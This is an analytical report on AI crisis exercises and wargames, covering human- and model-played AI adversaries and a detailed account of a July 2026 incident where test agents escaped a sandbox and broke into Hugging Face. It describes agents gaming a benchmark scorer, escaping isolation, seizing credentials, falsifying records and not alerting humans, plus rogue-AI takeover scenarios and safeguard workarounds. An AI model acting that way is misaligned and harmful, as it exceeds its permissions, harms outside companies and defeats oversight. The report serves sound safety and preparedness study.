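Experience from more than a dozen earlier exercises helped shape the *AI 2027* scenario, which now supplies the opening position and the pace of progress for further exercises. The later runs are therefore not independent evidence for the scenario. If the early players were wrong about how fast AI research speeds up, later players would inherit the mistake.

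The organisers claim only that the exercise has helped them and many participants think about how AGI might develop. The format suits that purpose, because a congressional aide who has spent an afternoon playing the head of an AI company will probably understand the pressure to keep up with China better than one who has only read about it.

### What a person brings to the part

The clearest advantage of having a human play the AI is that the AI's actions follow from its goals. In one run, the AI sought power but observed some ethical limits. The companies tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they found nothing wrong. In a scripted exercise, a planner would have had to decide beforehand that the AI would pass its tests, and the players would have learned little about why it passed.

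A person playing the AI can also refuse to do what the planners expect. *AI 2027* assumes AI systems will build ever more capable successors, but in another run all the AIs were misaligned and declined to build them because they thought they could not control them. The reasoning is plausible, since a misaligned AI has as much to lose from an uncontrollable successor as its makers do. Whether real systems would reason this way is disputed. An AI that held back might expect a rival company's AI to go ahead, which is the argument human developers give for not stopping.

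No exercise can settle that dispute, but the organisers learned from the run that their forecast depended on an assumption about what the AIs would want. The planners of Robot Insurgency had already decided everything its AI would do, so they could learn about the officials from it but not about the AI.

The third advantage is that a person playing the AI can react to the other players. When the humans agree to a shutdown, the AI player can hide, bargain or turn one government against another. In one of the exercises, the AIs exploited every conflict between the human players to advance their own aims. Van Riper could also react to Blue until control staff restricted him.

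### One person at human speed

The most obvious weakness of a human-played AI is speed. If a 30-minute round covers three months, each minute of play represents three days. The player has time to announce a strategy, such as copying the AI to rented servers, but not to work through the thousands of steps it would involve or to change course halfway. The player adapts about eight times in an afternoon, while a real system could try a new password within seconds of losing the old one.

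All the players work at the same compressed pace, which probably favours the humans. A president and an AI each make one set of moves per round, even though speed may be one of the AI's main advantages. The facilitator could correct for this by giving the AI extra moves, but would have to decide how many.

A person also tends to play the AI as a single character with one plan, while a developer may run many copies at once with different instructions. Many AI agents also took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Participants in the AI Futures Project's exercises reply that they try to represent this. In one run, copies with different instructions came into conflict. The participants argue that representing a few groups of AIs is enough for most purposes because computing power is so concentrated. In that run, the five largest groups controlled about 90 per cent of computing power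 and a similar share of money and influence.

Having one person play every copy of the AI shows who holds power better than it shows how the copies cooperate. One person who plays a thousand agents always knows what all of them know, so the agents never misunderstand one another or duplicate work. Some of those problems would return if several people played the AI. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* announced a role-playing game in which the players jointly act as a misaligned AI. Its makers designed it mainly to be fun, but an exercise could use the same setup. The AI Futures Project has considered using language models for the other characters in an online version of its exercise, which would let one person play without a facilitator.

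### Ideas from fiction

Most people know rogue AIs only from films and novels, so someone playing the AI with half an hour to think is likely to fall back on those portrayals. Dice helped a little by giving Adler a character with mixed motives, when a player choosing freely might have picked a villain. But rolling dice provides no information about how such a system would behave.

Script writers have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasts its view of loss of control with the Hollywood version, in which an AI suddenly takes over cyberspace and blacks out the grid. Robot Insurgency is close to that version. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the institute's researchers, expects human oversight to erode gradually and says this has already begun. A model might first withhold information, later mislead its operators, and only then act against their wishes, while appearing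 normal most of the time.

Smith and colleagues concede that nobody knows how a loss of control would come about, and say they emphasised it because the potential harm is so large. They also expect the US government to make its AI policy mainly in response to crises, so it makes sense to rehearse one. But by the time 26 people have died, the officials can no longer practise noticing that something is wrong. An exercise on a gradual loss of control would have to begin months earlier, with a model whose answers are slightly incomplete. It would resemble the prevention exercises in the 2005 manual more than a response exercise.

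### When the adjudicator guesses what the AI can do

Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. The facilitator has to decide whether those plans succeed, and may credit the AI with abilities that its player lacks. One participant complained that rulings in this kind of exercise depend on how much time the game master has for quick decisions.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay by a participant, describes a similar exercise in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut it down worldwide by unplugging the servers. The shutdown took a few months, during which a very capable copy escaped to a handful of computers. Nobody had to describe how the copy would win. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by a method none of them could imagine, so they had lost.

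The players may well have been right, but that part of the result was an opinion they could have given without playing. A rough calculation separates their guess from what the exercise might add. It assumes that a copy has the same chance of escaping each month until the shutdown is complete.

| Monthly chance of escape (assumed) | Contained if the shutdown takes one month | Contained if it takes three months |
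|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |

The humans probably win a three-month shutdown under one row's assumptions and probably lose it under the other's, and nobody in the exercise knows which row is right. Acting faster helps in both. Organisers can look for conclusions like this, which hold whatever the facilitator assumes, and treat the final score as much less important.

A victory for the AI is also more informative if the player's plan needed no unusual ability. If the AI at the water utility gets a password by asking the night operator for it, a more capable system could do the same, and the organisers can check by having somebody ring an operator and ask. If the AI wins because the facilitator rules that it can persuade anyone of anything, the result only reflects the facilitator's assumption. After playing, one participant thought that AIs could take over through persuasion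 quite early, but was unsure whether real ones would be as persuasive as those in the game.

A loss for the AI is harder to interpret than a win, because it may mean that the defences are good or that the person playing the AI ran out of ideas.

### Finding out who can act and whom to call

Some of the most useful questions about an AI crisis hardly depend on the AI's next move, such as who may order a company to switch off a data centre, which official calls the developer, and whether anyone has the developer's number. The principals in Robot Insurgency did not know which systems they could shut down or how to coordinate with the companies that owned them. Those gaps would exist against any AI, and a two-turn script was enough to expose them.

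Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped develop the exercises. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the participants' own government, to carry out cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, officials spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

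In the second turn, the planners introduced a rival model with similar abilities that anyone could download, which removed the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer. The planners had anticipated the officials' most obvious remedy and prepared a reason it would not be enough, much as the water utility's planners gave their intruder a second account. A script can do this once or twice if the players' first idea is easy to predict.

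The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a looser exercise, held in Washington in April 2025. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The scenario later added signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had developed AGI. Some participants played US agencies such as the CIA and others played foreign powers such as China, so China could react to American decisions. The institute does not mention anyone playing the AI, so new information about it presumably came from the organisers.

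One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events and thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. The institute concluded that existing crisis response methods may be unsuited to the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. A single workshop is weak evidence for this, particularly because the organisers had written the ambiguity into the scenario, but Huang's remark about missing plans matches what RAND's participants said.

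Governments and AI companies have held other exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political aftermath of a possible AI catastrophe (reprinted in Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI did not say in its statement who decides what the AI does in its exercises, but this may not matter much for the planning Axios describes, which is mainly about briefing members of Congress.

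These discussions leave out the telephone call itself, as tabletops do. The organisers could add a short drill in which a duty officer receives the Los Angeles report at night and has to reach someone at an AI company who is allowed to shut down a model. The drill would need one inject and nobody to play the AI. The evaluator would record how long the officer took to reach that person and how many people said the decision belonged to somebody else.

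## Language models playing the adversary

A person playing an AI has time for about eight moves in an afternoon. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer each of the players' moves almost at once, and organisers can run it again the next day with no memory of the first game. In the earlier notation, the adversary's move becomes:

*b*(*t*) ~ *M*(*q*, *H*(*t*))

*M* is the model, and *q* is the prompt, the written instructions for whom to play and what that party wants. The sign ~ means that the model draws its move from a range of possible moves, so the same prompt and history can produce different moves.

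Organisers who give a model this role may be making any of three claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model reacts to the players | Its moves change when theirs do, by more than they vary between identical runs |
| It reacts as the portrayed adversary would | Its moves resemble those of the real adversary, or of people who know that adversary well |
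| It shows how a misaligned AI system would act | It behaves like a system with aims of its own, which nobody has told to play a part |

### An AI plays Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia ran a wargame for 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The officers played NATO, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. Wolfe (2026) explains in *Playing the Adversary* that the institute was testing the AI, not the officers. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights, and sent warships to guard it.

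The institute gave the standard version of ChatGPT a prompt that set out Russia's strategic priorities and assigned a weight to each institution with a say in the decision, including the defence and foreign ministries and two intelligence services. The Putin regime had the largest weight. An escalation penalty averaged the risks of retaliation by NATO, disapproval in China and instability at home. The weights could change during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force.

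Each turn, the model weighed all this and produced a single national decision, which could contain several actions. It added a rationale of two or three sentences and a one-line view from each institution. A gamemaster checked for obvious errors and impossibilities but did not rewrite anything. Both sides made their opening moves simultaneously, then responded to each other over four more turns. Control staff added new developments on two of those turns. The NATO players had 30 minutes a turn to reach a majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although individual countries could still act.

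When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some NATO players wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged the model's play. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations, and found it consistent from turn to turn. But they found the model's Russia too calm. It never made a nuclear threat, approached another leader privately or did anything disproportionate. Some moves, such as a proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment, seemed to have no purpose. The model rarely explained why it chose one action over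 another, so the players struggled to read Russia's intentions. Wolfe wants the next version to start with a stated objective and to record the alternatives it rejects.

### How the weights steered the model

Wolfe attributes the calm partly to the text that language models learn from and partly to the escalation penalty, which favored caution. The published report does not give the weights, but an invented example shows how such a penalty could work. In the example, Russia can either block the Norwegian boarding party or seize the party's ship, and each institution scores both options out of ten.

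| | Weight | Block | Seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin regime | 0.4 | 7 | 8 |
| Defence ministry | 0.2 | 6 | 9 |
| Foreign ministry | 0.2 | 6 | 2 |
| Intelligence services | 0.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Escalation penalty | | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Score | | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The institutions rate both options equally, so the penalty determines the choice. If NATO now fires on a Russian vessel, the defence ministry's weight rises to 0.3 and the scores become 5.2 and 1.5, which narrows the gap only from 4.0 to 3.7. At that rate, NATO would have to use force 14 times before Russia seized a ship, but the game lasts only five turns.

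This fits the participants' complaint that Russia increased the pressure step by step whatever NATO did. Wolfe agrees that the adjustments were too small to change the model's behaviour much, and suggests larger shifts after events such as a humiliation. However, ChatGPT may never have done the calculation, because a prompt can't ensure that a language model applies the weights it is given.

### Whether the model reacts to the players

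The reply to Norway's boarding party looks like a reaction, since the footage and the protest both concerned the boarding, but the steady pressure looks more scripted. The institute played the game once, so nobody knows what Russia would have done if Norway had held back.

When a language model plays the adversary, organisers can restore the game to the moment before the boarding, remove the boarding and run the turn again, whereas they can only ask a human red cell what it would have done. The same method could supply the comparison that policy regret requires, at least for the adversary's next move. For example, the water utility could find out how its simulated intruder behaves with and without the email announcing the break-in.

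One rerun is not enough, though, because models' answers vary a good deal even when nothing has changed. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, asking each question five times. The five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a milder option in others.

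Suppose a language model playing Russia bans oil exports in 60 per cent of runs with a boarding and in 30 per cent of runs without one. If organisers run each version once, they have a 42 per cent chance of seeing the ban only after the boarding, a 12 per cent chance of seeing it only without the boarding, and a 46 per cent chance of seeing no difference. A hundred runs of each version would leave little doubt that the boarding makes a ban more likely.

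*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides evidence from longer games. Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models chose simultaneously, so they had to anticipate the opponent's current move but could react to earlier ones.

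The models used the history of play to forecast their opponents, often accurately, but they didn't always learn from it, and a good human red cell would probably have learned faster. Once the stakes were high, at least 60 per cent of Claude's moves went further than it had announced. Its opponents didn't adjust, although the pattern was in the record they were given. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would only threaten again, and lost to a nuclear attack.

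### Whether it reacts as the real adversary would

A language model playing Russia can respond to every move without responding as Russia's leaders would. Those leaders will not play the game, so researchers compare the models' responses with those of other people.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and menus of actions that students had used in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Every model's second-round rate was within that range or just below it.

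The fall may be due more to the test's design than to the models. The published prompt requires moves for both rounds in one answer, which suggests that the models chose their second moves without learning the results of the first round. The students had discussed those results. The students were also not experts. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which the models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

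A model that closely matched the Kremlin's past choices could still choose differently from the Kremlin in a new crisis, which is where planners most want its help. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that a model can match people's overall results without reproducing how individuals behave or decide. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people and models play standard strategic games differently, and that using newer models or different prompts does not remove the difference.

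The studies also differ on how aggressive models are. The six models that Solopova and colleagues tested mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. In Payne's tournament, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and no model made a concession. In the multiple-choice questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Part of that gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, so a 2 per cent chance at every decision would lead to nuclear use in 47 per cent of games, which is still only about half the rate Payne found.

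League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that models escalate because of how the games are designed. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even in a second version where Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so they can't say which difference explains why their results differ from his. Panda and Reddie (2026), whom they quote, instead blame training text that contains far more reasoning about escalation than about restraint, in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. To settle the question, League and Dawson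 propose running one model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

Deadlines may matter too. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with a deadline. If the six wins had been distributed at random among the 12 games, the chance of all six being in games with a deadline would have been about 3 per cent. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline might not be the cause.

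A planner can therefore probably make the same model play a patient Russia or a reckless one by changing a few lines of the prompt. The country named also affects the answers. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap might reflect real differences in doctrine or a stereotype, and their design can't distinguish the two.

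Better preparation could help. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, describes giving the model doctrine, historical cases and findings from human wargames. The stated aim is to explore possibilities, not to predict, which is a reasonable standard for most exercises. The institute's game produced several plausible Russian moves that a planner could use as ideas, but estimating how likely Russia is to make them requires a different source.

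### What role play shows about a misaligned model

Suppose the water utility tells a language model to play a rogue version of the utility's maintenance system that aims to change the chlorine dose unnoticed. If the model succeeds, the utility has learned what the model can do when given that aim, but not whether any real system would adopt it.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. A score combining them correlated strongly (*r* = 0.84) with how often models failed in a range of risk scenarios. Role play can provide evidence about capability and evasion, but not about motive, because the prompt supplies it. *The Shadow Self* (2026) separates misuse, malfunction and misalignment by what triggers the harmful act. In an exercise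 the trigger is the organiser's instruction, so a hostile move shows that the model does what it is told.

An instructed model may also hide its intentions differently from a misaligned one. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned AI agents to find the one with permission to deceive them. Over 415 sessions, they identified it 56.6 per cent of the time, while a simple statistical model using surface features of the answers did so 75.6 per cent of the time. If the utility trained its staff to look for those features, they might still miss a model concealing aims of its own, because the features come from a model that was told to lie.

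Organisers also cannot rely on the model's private notes to reveal its aims. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses such notes to study how models justify their behaviour, but cautions against treating them as a transparent view of the models' thinking. An actually misaligned model would also have a reason to play the adversary badly, since a convincing performance would help the defenders prepare.

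Role play is still useful for finding weaknesses, because another attacker could exploit them whatever its motives. A model may also represent the pace of an AI adversary better than a person does. Some of the attachés said the speed of Russia's replies kept them under constant pressure.

GPT-5.2's change under deadlines matters for misalignment testing because a model that seems restrained in one set of conditions may not be in another. But Payne had cast it as the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis, so its escalation is not evidence that it had goals of its own.

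### Many runs, one bias

League and Dawson say that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people might need months to play dozens. The extra runs make rare moves easier to find. If a model makes an unusual move in 5 per cent of runs, organisers need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

No group of attachés will play the game 59 times. Organisers can have models play the defenders as well, but then they learn nothing about the attachés. Alternatively, they can keep the attachés as players and, at a few important points, rerun only the adversary's reply several times. The attachés would face one of the replies and could discuss the others afterwards.

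Running more games makes the result more precise but doesn't correct a bias in the model. If a model plays Russia too cautiously, a thousand games would only measure that caution more precisely. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. Using models from several companies would expose some of these biases, but not the ones they share. All six of the models that Solopova and colleagues tested, for example, preferred cooperative explanations. Organisers also need to record the exact version they used, because a company may update its model between exercises.

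Models rarely refused outright to answer the multiple-choice questions. GLM-4.7 refused most often, five times in more than 47,000 answers. But those questions only asked for a policy recommendation, and models might well refuse more often if asked to plan an attack on a water plant. Controllers can see a refusal and take over. A model that keeps playing but holds back is worse for the exercise, because evaluators may credit the defenders with stopping an attack the model never seriously attempted. Payne suspects that training to avoid harmful answers made GPT-5.2 passive in the games without deadlines, though he can't prove it from outside the company.

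Organisers may also want to let a model adjudicate. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had models rule on 378 player actions while keeping the dice rolls fixed. When a model set the odds itself, running it again changed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes. When it could only adjust a figure from the rulebook, the share fell to 3 to 6 per cent. These figures measure how consistent the rulings were, not whether they were correct. Epstein works with the project that makes the exercise, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Epstein recommends choosing the method of adjudication before choosing the model, and reporting how often the model's rulings change when it is run again. It would also be wise to use different models as adversary and judge, since a model might favour its own plans.

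### Checking moves against the ground truth

In the Arctic game, Russia offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, though it does not sell Poland any. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform under the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. The gamemaster, who reviewed moves only lightly, had allowed both.

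The gas offer was a mistake. The safety zone is harder to classify, because a real government might invent a legal basis for its actions. Wolfe counts the false citation as an error, but also praises the model for making up a legal framework that forced the allies to debate how to answer it. A gamemaster needs to know whether a false statement is a bluff or a mistake, because only a bluff should stay in the game. The prompt could require the model to list privately, with each move, the statements it intends as lies. The list might be wrong, but the gamemaster would know where to look first.

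Russia's reply to the boarding had five parts, and if each took four minutes to check, the players would wait 20 minutes and lose the benefit of the model's speed. Limiting the adversary to two or three actions a turn would shorten the wait, as would a written ground truth covering the facts the adversary is most likely to use, such as who buys Russian gas or which accounts have access to the chlorine pumps.

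A gamemaster who checks the model's moves can also change the adversary. If the gamemaster rejects every move that seems out of character, the adversary will become the Russia that the gamemaster expects, much as control staff in Millennium Challenge made the enemy fit the timetable. The log should therefore record each rejection and the reason for it, so that evaluators can see how much of the adversary's play came from the model.

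At the water utility, the gamemaster would also have to decide whether each login worked. An isolated copy of the network could determine this automatically, as in Locked Shields, but the model would then be acting on real computers, and the organisers would have to be sure it could not reach systems outside the copy.

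## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of exercise design

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test network that OpenAI thought was isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and act on the results. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. No person chose their moves against Hugging Face, so the intrusion gives some idea of what an exercise against AI agents would have to reproduce.

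Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the company's response. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was written on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. It examines the agents' conduct using about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

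### Two companies, each with half the evidence

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | | A team sees an agent exchanging messages through an internal server, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to agents taking ExploitGym. The on-call team advises that the test can continue |
| 4 to 7 July | | An internal server fails. Staff find that agents have taken control of it, replace it and resume testing |
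| 11 to 13 July | Agents break in over a weekend. Staff shut them out on the Monday | Testing continues |
| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Staff contact Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | A new alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, with no sign of a connection |
| 20 July | Staff recognise credentials that OpenAI has found | Staff conclude that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

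OpenAI therefore had warnings from late May, more than six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led it to respond earlier. Its staff had repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for incidents had not realized that agents were using it to communicate.

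Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole intrusion. The company had informed the police but did not know which model was behind the attack. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 log entries with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack commands. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

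The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day. It had already disabled ExploitGym, and by 23 July it reported having shut down the family of models mainly involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. Four days later it found one more version still running.

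### Scale and motive

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them met on an improvised message board and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Some 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents gained administrator-level access in several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after running their first command there.

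Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to cheat on the test by finding its solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat but think most were looking for information on how the scoring program worked, rather than for solutions. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. These agents had worked out the answers another way within hours but believed the scorer would check their methods and fail them.

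The agents attacked a real company largely to get around that check, but OpenAI had not included it. They could have submitted their answers and passed.

The evidence on motive is good but not conclusive. An AI classifier labelled about 60 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as mainly trying to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

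### What each kind of exercise could represent

The ratings in this table are analysis based on the published accounts. Nobody has tested them in an exercise.

| Feature of the intrusion | MSEL | Human red cell | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents acting at once | Partly: it can deliver alarms in ten places, but not the coordination behind them | Poorly: a few people cannot pursue hundreds of lines of attack | Well, if organisers can contain many copies |
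| Changes of course after obstacles | Only for obstacles that planners foresee | Well, at human speed | Well, and organisers can rerun the decision |
| An unknown culprit | Well | Adds little | Adds little beyond realistic logs |
| A developer that is both source and responder | Well, if the developer's own staff play | Adds little | Adds little |
| Aims outside the usual profiles | Well, if planners copy a known case | Partly: people may drift towards a familiar villain | Partly: a prompt can supply the aim, but then the aim is the organisers' |

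### Hundreds of copies

The agents divided up the work. One inherited another's notes and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. After a discovery on the morning of 11 July, hundreds stopped their other work and turned to Hugging Face. A red cell of eight people could imitate the division of labour, but not the number of attacks or how quickly the agents changed target together.

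The agents also interfered with one another. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as consent. Another impersonated a fellow agent by accident. A single person playing every agent would leave out these mistakes, which sometimes give defenders an opportunity.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven identified in the analysis as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. If its staff had changed a setting that night, they could easily have credited the change with stopping the attack. Exercise organisers can prevent this mistake by recording why the adversary slows down and telling the evaluators afterwards.

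On 19 July, after the earlier agents had been stopped, agents built on a different model found material their predecessors had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. A human red cell could simulate this fairly easily by replacing its members halfway through an exercise and giving the new members only the notes and passwords that the defenders had not found.

### Obstacles, and the people who put them there

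When OpenAI replaced the compromised server, it closed the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. A planner could script this second route in an MSEL, like the water utility's second account. But the agents kept finding more, so an MSEL with one spare would soon run out of routes.

Not every agent persisted. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' stolen credentials, one agent mistook the resulting error for an overloaded service and decided to wait. Others had turned back to OpenAI's own server, where they obtained administrator credentials that day. A red cell that responds cleverly to every setback would therefore be a reasonably realistic model of the whole group, but not of most individual agents.

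The agents adapted much more to obstacles than to the defenders who put them in place. In the earlier notation, the history *H*(*t*) on which they acted contained the obstacles they met but very little about what the defenders knew or would do next. Players facing such an adversary could still learn something from setting a trap, because these agents rarely considered whether somebody was watching.

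### Finding the source and stopping it

In RAND's script, officials learned in the second turn that AI agents were to blame. In July the responders had to discover whose agents they were, and the decisive evidence was two lists, each held by a different company. An MSEL can reproduce this problem without a live adversary. Control staff give one team a list of the credentials it has found and the other a list of those it has replaced, then measure how long the teams take to compare them. Each team should also have a plausible reason to call the other about something else, as OpenAI did on 17 July.

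Someone from the developer has to take part as a player. If a controller in the SimCell speaks for the developer instead, the planners will already have made the decisions that mattered most, which were to let the test continue on 27 June and to resume it on 7 July. The players should see the early alerts mixed with false ones and not labelled "rogue AI".

OpenAI has since tightened its rules and now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it makes that claim already knowing what to look for. A no-notice drill could, however, test the 30-minute rule. A controller would send one ambiguous alert on a Saturday night, and an evaluator would time how long the person on call took to pause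 a valuable training run.

The developer also controls much of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for their data and the choice of dates to cover, and the two sides agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the large amount of material, but copies of that model had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. An exercise could make players decide who will check the developer's account and which AI tools that person can trust. It could also block the victim's usual tools. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact, but might have struggled to work out the extent of the damage without another model to turn to.

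### An adversary that wants to pass a test

None of the five types in the 2005 manual's "Universal Adversary" fits these agents. The investigators listed motives including getting information about the scorer, gaining access to shared infrastructure and helping other agents, but not money, politics or harming Hugging Face. Responders who assumed they were dealing with a thief might have protected the wrong things.

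Planners could describe such an adversary by its task instead of its cause. The ground truth would record what somebody had asked the system to do, why it could not be done, and how the system misjudged the consequences. The first two matter a great deal. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The figures don't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, since most agents with a hard task never joined the board, but they are a better guide to where trouble will start than a list of hostile groups.

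A human red cell can work from that description if its members resist stealing whatever looks valuable. Organisers could also prompt a language model to play the part. But to see whether a model adopts the aim by itself, they would have to give it an impossible task and real tools, which is roughly how the July intrusion began.

### How strategic the agents were

Some evidence supports the picture of a misaligned AI as a strategic adversary. The agents pursued an unauthorised aim over several days, pooled their discoveries and collected access that might be useful later. Two-thirds of the 100 sampled agents showed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds but carried on. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

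The agents also falsified records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, and they left their own reasoning untouched even though it described the cheating openly. An adversary trying to outwit human defenders would presumably have altered that reasoning first.

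The agents' planning was also patchy, and many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for permission to see the data, using email access it had found in a system the agents had hacked. Another vetoed this as manipulation of an outsider, and the first dropped the idea. That objection was odd given that the agents were already breaking into systems, and a determined adversary would have sent the email.

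OpenAI regards the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusual persistence and contact between agents. In its preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". Both views can be right, because a rare combination of circumstances can recur when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator used familiar techniques, though with new speed and autonomy.

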